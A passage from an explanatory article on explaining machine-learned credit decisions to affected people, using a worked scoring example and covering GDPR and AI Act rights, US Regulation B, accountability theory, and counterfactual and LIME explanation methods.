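# Explaining machine-learned decisions to the people they affect, and what the unexplained part means for accountability

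## What does it mean to explain a machine's decision to the person it affects?

Explaining a machine-learned decision means telling a person why a statistical model trained on past cases led an institution to refuse them a loan, reject their job application or flag their benefit claim. Computer scientists who build methods for describing how models reach their outputs call their field explainable AI, or XAI. Lawyers and philosophers ask what such an explanation is supposed to do for the affected person. Both groups face the same difficulty: the explanations that can be computed for a complex model usually describe only part of what it did, but the institution still has to answer for the whole decision.

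### From inputs to a score, and from a score to a decision

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. To train one for lending, a bank uses the files of past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. A computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match as closely as possible who repaid and who defaulted. The bank then keeps those numbers fixed. For each new applicant, it enters the facts on file (the inputs) into the formula, which produces a single number, the score.

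To turn scores into decisions, someone at the bank chooses a threshold based on how much risk the bank wants to take. The software then approves everyone who scores at or above the threshold and refuses everyone below it. The distance between a score and the threshold is the margin. Moving the threshold changes decisions without changing any scores.

Take an invented bank and an invented applicant, Ana. Most of the bank's score comes from a rule that would fit on a postcard:

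explained part = 400 + 4 × income + 5 × savings − 20 × missed payments

Income and savings are in thousands of euros. The bank can state this part of the score, and anyone can check it. Its actual model then adds a residual, an amount between −15 and +15 that varies by applicant and that nobody can put into words. Approval needs a final score of 550.

| | Ana's figures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 400 |
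| Income | €30,000 | +120 |
| Savings | €4,000 | +20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −20 |
| **Explained part** | | **520** |
| Residual | | −5 |
| **Final score** | | **515** |

Ana falls 35 points short and the bank refuses the loan. The −5 is the net effect of many small adjustments, each tied to a particular combination of inputs. These adjustments improved the model's predictions during training, but they follow no rule short enough to tell her.

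Real models are often hard to understand as a whole even when their parts are simple. The most common type in British finance is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no tests. One tree is easy to read, but the combined effect of hundreds is hard to follow. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms.

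The bank could drop the residual and lend on the postcard rule alone. Lenders who prefer the complicated model usually cite its accuracy, and some evidence supports them. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, using a standard measure, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A logistic regression, which weighs and adds up inputs much as the postcard rule does, scored 0.734. A neural network scored 0.792, so it ordered about six more pairs in every hundred correctly. Convenience is another reason. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez told a 2022 panel that developers find it easier to train an opaque model and offer a partial view of it afterwards, according to the Schwartz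 Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*.

### Three things people call an explanation

Ana asks the bank why it made its decision. In many places she has a legal right to ask, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such rights in EU data-protection law and American lending law. But "why" can be a request for at least three different things.

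She might want a causal account of the computation, covering the inputs, the operations run on them, and the resulting 515. Such an account is faithful if it reports what actually produced the number. The postcard rule is a faithful account of 520 points and leaves out the rest. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Explainability* points out that even a complete causal account covers only how the model used the inputs and leaves open whether the model is right.

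Or she might want the reasons in favour of refusing her, which philosophers have long distinguished from causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which explains why she introduced it but is not a reason in favour of it. A similar distinction applies to Ana's score. Her missed payment helped to produce the 515, and it also counts, at least a little, in favour of caution about lending to her. The −5 also helped to produce the 515, but the bank cannot tell whether it reflects anything about Ana that would count as a reason to refuse her.

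A person can dispute a reason by denying that it is valid or by raising another that overrides it, as *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) sets out. Ana cannot dispute the arithmetic of a rule that deducts 20 points for one missed payment, but she can argue that a payment she missed while in hospital is poor evidence about whether she will repay. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that borrowers mostly need reasons they can dispute in this way. It uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a result and what supports it, and concludes that a legal right to explanation must cover what supports the result.

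What counts as a good enough reason also depends on the setting. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, imagines a doctor and a judge who both rely on statistics about a person's postcode. This seems fine when the doctor is choosing patients for extra screening. But a prisoner refused parole on that basis would rightly object that how their neighbours tend to behave is irrelevant. Lending falls awkwardly between the two, because banks have always used group statistics but a refusal affects one person.

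The third thing that passes for an explanation is a story that merely sounds right. Suppose a clerk who sees only Ana's file and the refusal tells her that the missed payment sank her application. She may well be satisfied with that. But without the missed payment, the explained part of her score would have been 540, and if the residual had stayed at −5, she would have scored 535, still too low. Boris Babic of the University of Toronto, on the same panel as Doshi-Velez, gave a cruder example in which a judge denies parole and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

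People also tell plausible but unreliable stories about their own decisions, often sincerely. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had covertly manipulated. The paper is about language models that explain human choices, but its warning that a plausible explanation doesn't show where a decision came from applies here too. According to *Explainability*, a judge could seldom say exactly how much each fact weighed, and would more likely offer a carefully curated narrative afterwards.

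An after-the-fact account of a decision can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the decision was made. A judge's written reasons may be a poor record of the judge's thinking and still give an appeal court something definite to test against the law. Such an account does harm when someone passes it off as a description of what caused the decision, and an institution can have a motive to do so. Sullivan notes that a company trying to win trust or sell more can measure which wording does that best, whether or not the wording is faithful to the model.

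### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Different kinds of obstacles can prevent Ana from getting a full causal account of the decision. The scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises. Someone may be hiding the model's workings on purpose. The workings may be open, but readable only by people with technical training. Or the model may operate in a way, and on a scale, that human reasoning cannot follow, even for a trained reader with full access.

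Disclosure completely solves the problem of secrecy. If Ana's bank had kept its postcard rule confidential, publishing it would show where 520 of her points came from. When the problem is a lack of expertise, disclosure works only with help. If the bank published the rule as computer code, Ana would need an adviser who could read it. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem of scale and complexity. The bank could release every number in its model, and experts could recompute the −5 exactly without being able to state a rule that produces it.

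Explanation faces several obstacles in practice. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The company that owns it will not disclose how it works, which has hampered the long argument over whether it is racially biased. *Explainability* questions whether access alone would settle that argument if the model turned out to have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Firms may not fully understand the models they use either. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms using AI or planning to said they only partly understood the technology they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers. Better contracts or better-trained staff could presumably fix some of this lack of understanding, but not the −5.

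### What the explanation is for

Whether an answer is good depends on why Ana is asking. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes, which they call justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification, in their sense, concerns the grounds for using the model at all, for everyone the bank applies it to. Part of it is epistemic and concerns whether the model predicts reliably. The evidence for this is the model's overall track record, which experts have to produce because an ordinary applicant couldn't. The other part is moral and includes fairness and legitimacy. A more accurate model can be less fair. In Alcarva's comparison, the more accurate neural network approved applicants from a marginalised group at only 58% of the rate for others, against 67% under the simple model, though a correction during training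 raised the network's figure to 85% with little loss of accuracy. Results like these from Ana's bank would bear on whether it should be using its model, but they would not explain why she scored 515.

Górski uses "justification" differently, to mean the legal reasons behind a single decision. Huang and Grote also acknowledge an opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular case. They distinguish justification from explanation because the information that would defend a model for a whole population may not help one person understand a refusal.

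Recourse is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing something within one's power. For Ana, a recourse recommendation might be to earn €39,000 a year, which would add 36 points and bring her to 551 if the residual stayed at −5. Telling her that she would have passed if she were three years younger would not give her recourse. In this cooperative setting, she assumes that the decision was sound and that the advice reflects how the model really works.

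Contestability does not assume that trust, and it concerns decisions already made. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they also count demands for review, correction or a rerun. The relationship is adversarial. The affected person has to find the error, and the bank may have little interest in helping. The information need not explain the decision. For instance, knowing how uncertain the model was about Ana could help her case.

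Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they ask the person contesting it only for the first. Suppose Ana finds that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Correcting the file raises the explained part of her score to 540, but nobody can know the new residual in advance, so her new score could be anywhere from 525 to 555. Approval is possible but not assured, which justifies a review but not yet a reversal. Only rerunning the model will settle whether she qualifies. She also depends on the bank having kept the file, because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest an input that was never on record.

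### Answering to someone

Accountability concerns the bank's relations with others besides Ana. The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens gives the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Ana's case, the actor is the bank, and the forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because this distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

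By this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. If the bank published its whole model on a website, it would inform everyone but would not have to answer to anyone in particular. A letter to Ana would not make the bank accountable either, even if it clearly explained the 520 points.

Ana has no obvious place in a relationship between two parties. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes adding the public as a third party, alongside the developers or operators of a system and the regulators who oversee them, with courts often acting as arbiter. Including the public matters because people harmed by a system face their own barriers to demanding changes, even where an official forum exists.

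The actor has to defend its conduct. For the bank, this includes why it chose this model over a simpler one, whether it tested the model, why it set the threshold at 550, and how it handled Ana's complaint. The bank could explain all of this fully without being able to say where five points came from. But it also chose to let those points count towards refusals, so it has to defend making decisions about people partly on grounds that nobody can state.

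Ana's refusal therefore raises two questions. First, if a decision-maker can put only part of a score into words, what can it tell the affected person that is faithful to the computation and good enough for recourse or a challenge? Second, if nobody can put the residual into words, can a forum still make the decision-maker explain and defend its conduct, judge that conduct and impose consequences, or does the residual prevent the forum from doing so for some of that conduct?

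## What explanation can people demand by law?

In the European Union, Ana could rely on two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to information about automated decisions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems. In the United States, a rule from the 1970s requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. None of these laws mentions a score that its makers can explain only in part, so courts and regulators have to work out what explanation a decision-maker must give in that case.

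### The disputed right in the GDPR

A French law of January 1978 stopped courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated means, and an EU directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Article 22 of the GDPR retains this right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

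A bank can still automate its lending decisions if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for a person at the bank to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

That list doesn't include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties by themselves. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

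Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that EU law would give people a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that Article 15's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what an institution must tell people when it obtains their data, usually before it has decided anything. At that stage, it can only describe how its system works in general. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, people can demand only a general description under that article.

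Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. On the narrow reading, Ana's bank could send her a leaflet saying that it considers income, savings and missed payments, but on the broader one it would have to tell her something about her own 515.

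### When the score comes from another company

Until 2023, it was also unclear which company had to provide the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, clarified this in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and requested that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

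The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to order anything more. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden noticed that she could be left without an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not owe her one, because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

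The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, and the CJEU accepted this as strong reliance. The CJEU also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an institution can violate it even if nobody complains.

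Ana's bank built its own model and lets software apply the threshold, so Article 22 covers the bank directly. If the bank had bought her score from an agency and followed such scores almost every time, the agency would have to give her the information. The bank could avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer decide, but only if the officer really weighed her case. Rijo notes that EU data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a "token review" is not enough.

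### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute over whether people have a right to an explanation ended with the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B, finding that it hadn't told CK enough to understand her score. The company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but D&B supplied nothing further.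 The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, so CK had to sue again.

This time the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value D&B gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

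The court had reason to want a check. The information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profiling actually used had rated her as not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month. If the court was right, D&B had described to CK a calculation that didn't produce the refusal.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) requires. In paragraph 57 of the judgment, the judges recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached. Much like Selbst and Powles, they reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which people can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

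Under paragraph 58, a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. An explanation that merely fits the outcome is therefore not enough, and D&B's statement about equal weighting would fail if it described a different calculation. According to paragraphs 64 and 65, if D&B had withheld the profile it really used, CK could demand it under her right to see her own data. If the two results differed, D&B also had to explain how it had reached the one it used.

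The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59, a company can't meet this requirement by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step. Under paragraph 61, it must explain even complex operations in a way that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used.

The most practical suggestion, in paragraph 62, is that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges don't use the term. Ana's bank could rerun its whole model on a copy of her file with the income raised to €39,000 and tell her whether she would have passed. That answer would be true even though nobody can describe the residual in words.

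### Keeping a secret from the customer but not from the court

D&B's other defence was trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company can't decide for itself to withhold an explanation it thinks would expose a trade secret or another customer's data. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because national law can't decide in advance a question that must be weighed case by case.

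Data-protection authorities and courts can examine the information without making it public. The authorities' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and the EU's trade-secrets directive lets courts limit who may read documents or attend hearings. CK might therefore receive a short explanation while a judge examined the formula behind it.

This arrangement gives a forum, in Bovens's sense, access to material that the affected person never sees. It also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a company could invent an explanation. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to test D&B's account against other people's scores. Where D&B claims secrecy, an authority or court can do the testing for her. But when a company claims no secret and sends a short, plausible explanation, the customer may have little reason to suspect that anything is wrong. CK's case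 was unusual because her two results so obviously disagreed.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

The expert's list assumed that D&B's method had a formula and that each factor had its own value, much like Ana's postcard rule. The obstacles to explaining it were secrecy and perhaps CK's lack of expertise. The court did not consider a model too complex for even its makers to explain, so several questions remain open.

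One question is how much of a score an explanation must cover. Suppose Ana's bank tells her that a simple rule gave her 520 points, that many small adjustments based on combinations of her data took off 5, and that she needed 550. This short, true explanation probably satisfies the judgment, since she would know which data counted and roughly how much, and that the adjustments didn't decide her case.

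Another applicant has an income of €32,000, savings of €5,000 and no missed payments. The postcard rule gives 553, which would be enough. If the residual is −5, the final score is 548 and the bank refuses. The same wording is much less satisfactory here, because the refusal is due to the residual, which nobody can explain.

The judgment can be read in two ways in such a case. On the strict reading, complexity never excuses a company, so a bank that can't explain a refusal breaches Article 15 whenever an applicant asks about it, and would have to stop leaving such decisions to that model. On the lenient reading, the bank needs to say only which data it used and what change would have altered the result, which it can do with any model it can rerun, however opaque. Paragraphs 61 and 62 favour the lenient reading, but it fits less well with paragraph 56, where the judges said that people need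 to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. An applicant could learn that another €1,000 of income would have changed the result and still not know why €32,000 was too little in their case.

The judgment also sets no standard of accuracy for explanations that a separate method produces after training. Many lenders' models contain no simple rule, so the lenders explain a decision using a simpler approximation of the model, which may be close or poor. Describing the approximation's principles doesn't necessarily describe the principles "actually applied".

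### Enforcement, and an attempt to rewrite the rule

National authorities have begun to enforce the duty. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it, according to Rijo. In Germany, Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. Its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company hadn't properly answered when they asked why.

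The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data-protection authorities asked for the changes to be clarified. They also warned that a request made for reasons unrelated to data protection shouldn't automatically count as abuse under a separate plan to let companies reject abusive requests for personal data. That plan could affect someone like Ana, who may want an explanation to prepare a complaint about a loan.

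The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the larger change. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The text that the Council's presidency proposed in April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but would still make automation easier to justify. A bank could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. This is a real concession for ordinary lending, because a loan officer could nearly always make the decision.

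The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two sides can start negotiating a final text only after that, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until they finish, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

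Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. Rijo notes that since 5 February 2026, British law has generally permitted significant automated decisions if the institution provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right has a gap when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. If a loan officer reads Ana's score, thinks about it and refuses her, the decision may not be "solely" automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers this situation because it applies to decisions that a deployer, the Act's word for an institution using an AI system, bases on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations"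 of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR has provided it for most fully automated decisions, so Article 86 applies mainly to decisions that involve a human.

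It is not entirely clear when Article 86 began to apply. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment left on the original timetable, so on a plain reading people have been able to use it since August. A bank might object that the rule defining high-risk systems is itself in Chapter III, so legally no such systems exist until that rule applies. The counter-argument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. A court will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

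Even if the right already applies, the duties that would make it useful don't apply until December 2027. Chapter III will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, and will require the companies that build such systems to give deployers whatever information the system can provide to help explain its output. Until then, Ana may have a right to an explanation without knowing she can use it, and her bank's software supplier doesn't have to help the bank answer her.

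Article 86 also requires less detail than the CJEU did. "Main elements" implies that a deployer can leave out minor ones. A residual of −5 is surely minor in a score that missed the threshold by 35, but for the applicant who scored 548, the residual is almost certainly a main element. The Act doesn't specify what a deployer should do if it can't describe a main element.

### Specific reasons in American lending

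In the United States, the duty to explain credit decisions grew out of anti-discrimination law. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from refusing people because of characteristics such as sex. It soon added race, religion and others, and began requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals, which makes a forbidden motive harder to hide. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

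The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant didn't meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank would therefore break the law if it told Ana only that she scored 515 and needed 550.

The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

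The commentary also suggests how to pick the reasons from a scoring system. One method is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who passed or only just passed. Suppose applicants who barely pass at Ana's bank average €35,000 in income, €6,000 in savings, one missed payment and a residual of zero, which gives them 550 points.

| | Average for those who just pass | Ana | Shortfall |
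|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +140 | +120 | 20 |
| Savings | +30 | +20 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | −5 | 5 |

The bank would give Ana two reasons, income and savings. It wouldn't mention the missed payment, since applicants who barely pass have one too. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results. If applicants in general rarely missed payments, comparing Ana with all of them could put the missed payment on her list, and the bank could lawfully give her either list.

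These methods work well for a points system in which each factor has its own score. In a complex model, an input may affect the score a lot or not at all, depending on the other inputs. The lender then needs another method to divide the score among the inputs before it can choose the principal reasons, and different methods can produce different reasons.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in a circular that they couldn't use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own methods was no defence. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to tick the nearest reason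 on the regulation's sample form if it didn't reflect the real one.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders have lost an official warning about how the CFPB would apply the rule to them, but they must still give accurate, specific reasons. That requirement comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

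From 21 July 2026, the CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026) changed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but left the notice requirement unchanged. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that hit one group much harder than others. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending. An American applicant can still demand the reasons for a refusal, but has lost one way to use the regulation against a model whose harm shows up only across a whole group.

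Some states are adding their own rights. California's privacy regulator has finalised rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules will let people ask a business how such technology reached a significant decision about them. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial-privacy law, so the rules may matter more to job applicants and tenants than to borrowers like Ana.

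### What happens to the part left out

All of these laws allow an explanation to be incomplete, but they draw the line in different places.

| | Who must explain | What the explanation must contain | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a credit agency whose score is decisive | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | The full formula and a description of every step |
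| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, even if a human decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Minor elements |
| Regulation B | The lender | The specific, principal reasons | Lesser factors, and how or why each factor counted |

Ana's residual is small compared with the 35 points she was short, and a bank that explained the rest honestly would probably comply with all of these laws. American law would require the least, since "income" and "savings" might be enough of an explanation. The GDPR would require the bank to help her understand the result, for instance with a counterfactual.

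The case of the applicant who scored 548 is harder. Under Regulation B, the bank would have to trace the residual back to particular inputs and name the ones that mattered most. If it can't do this accurately, it can't lawfully blame savings just because savings is a familiar reason. The notice needn't tell the applicant what to change. Under the GDPR, the bank might comply by truthfully stating what change would have led to approval, without saying what the residual responded to or why the applicant fell short. Before giving either explanation, the bank has to compute something true about a model that it can't fully describe.

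## How is an explanation computed for one person's decision?

With most methods for explaining a single decision, the bank runs the model again on altered copies of the person's file and compares the scores, so nobody has to read the model itself. The three best-known methods, counterfactual search, LIME and SHAP, differ in which copies the bank makes and how it summarizes the results. Each method is used to answer a different question, so Ana could receive three accurate explanations of the same refusal that have little in common.

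### Searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation tells Ana what change to her file would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand, contest or change a decision without describing the model's internal workings. Many changes would usually work, so they look for the smallest. For Ana's bank, the search is:

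find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 550

Here x is Ana's real file, x′ is an altered copy, f is the bank's whole model, including the residual, and d measures how far apart the two files are.

A computer can shrink a single quantity more easily than it can respect a condition, so Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty and minimise this sum:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

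The target score y′ is 550. The first term grows as the copy's score gets further from the target, and the second grows as the copy gets further from the real file. The program starts with random values and adjusts them gradually to reduce the sum. It then raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, and repeats the process until the score is close enough to the target. Training a model works in much the same way, except that it changes the model rather than the files.

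Ana's case can be worked out by hand if the unexplained −5 stays fixed. She is 35 points short, and each extra €1,000 of income adds 4 points, so €8,750 more income would bring her to exactly 550. An extra €7,000 in savings would do the same, at 5 points per €1,000. Clearing the missed payment would still leave her at 535, so it isn't a counterfactual explanation by itself.

A real search reruns the whole model, and the residual may change with the income. Because the residual always lies between −15 and +15, the lowest income that would get Ana approved could be anywhere from €33,750 to €41,250. The bank can find the figure by trying different incomes.

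Whether the income change or the savings change is "smaller" depends on d. Leave aside the missed payment, which Ana can't undo. If the bank simply counts euros, saving €7,000 is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| ÷ typical spread of the input

For the typical spread they use the median absolute deviation. For income, this is the median of the distances between each customer's income and the median income. Suppose it is €10,000 for income and €4,000 for savings. Ana's income would have to rise by 0.875 of a typical spread, or her savings by 1.75, so income is now the smaller change.

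A third option is to square the changes before adding them, which favours small changes to several inputs over a large change to one. Measured in plain euros, the nearest approval then requires about €3,400 more income and €4,300 more savings. The bank could defend any of the three measures, and each leads to different advice.

Wachter and colleagues found much larger differences between distance measures when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When the search measured changes by plain squared differences, it raised the grade average to 5.3, which is off the usual American scale, and barely changed the exam score. With the researchers' preferred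 measure, it kept the grade average the same and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both searches also changed the student's race to white, showing that the network's prediction depended on race.

The institution chooses the measure. Wachter and colleagues call theirs a sensible first choice that others should adapt to the task, and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) worry that deciding what to disclose gives a company a lot of power over the applicant, which it may use for its own benefit. For example, if Ana's bank also sells savings accounts, it might prefer the measure that leads to advice about saving.

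The search requires only the ability to run the model on invented files, but it usually goes faster with access to the model's internals, which can show which changes will raise the score. The result is a set of changes that would get Ana approved, though she may not be able to make them. It also doesn't tell her everything that counted against her. If the bank tells her only about income, she won't find out that the missed payment lowered her score by 20 points. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

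### A simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) shows how the score responds to each input among people much like Ana. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that a simple formula may describe a complicated model well enough for people similar to one person, even if no simple formula describes it for everyone, much as a short enough stretch of a curved road looks nearly straight.

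To use LIME, the bank invents several thousand applicants by randomly varying Ana's income, savings and missed payments. It runs them all through its full model and records the scores. It then gives each invented applicant a weight, which is close to 1 for someone very like Ana and close to 0 for someone very different. Here are three of them, each with one missed payment:

| Income | Savings | Score from the full model | Weight |
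|---|---|---|---|
| €32,000 | €4,000 | 531 | 0.96 |
| €29,000 | €6,000 | 520 | 0.77 |
| €45,000 | €8,000 | 607 | 0.04 |

These weights equal exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from Ana, measured in typical spreads, and σ, here 1, sets the width of the neighbourhood. The bank chooses both the distance measure and the width.

Finally, the bank fits a simple formula g to the scores by minimising:

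sum over all invented applicants z of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

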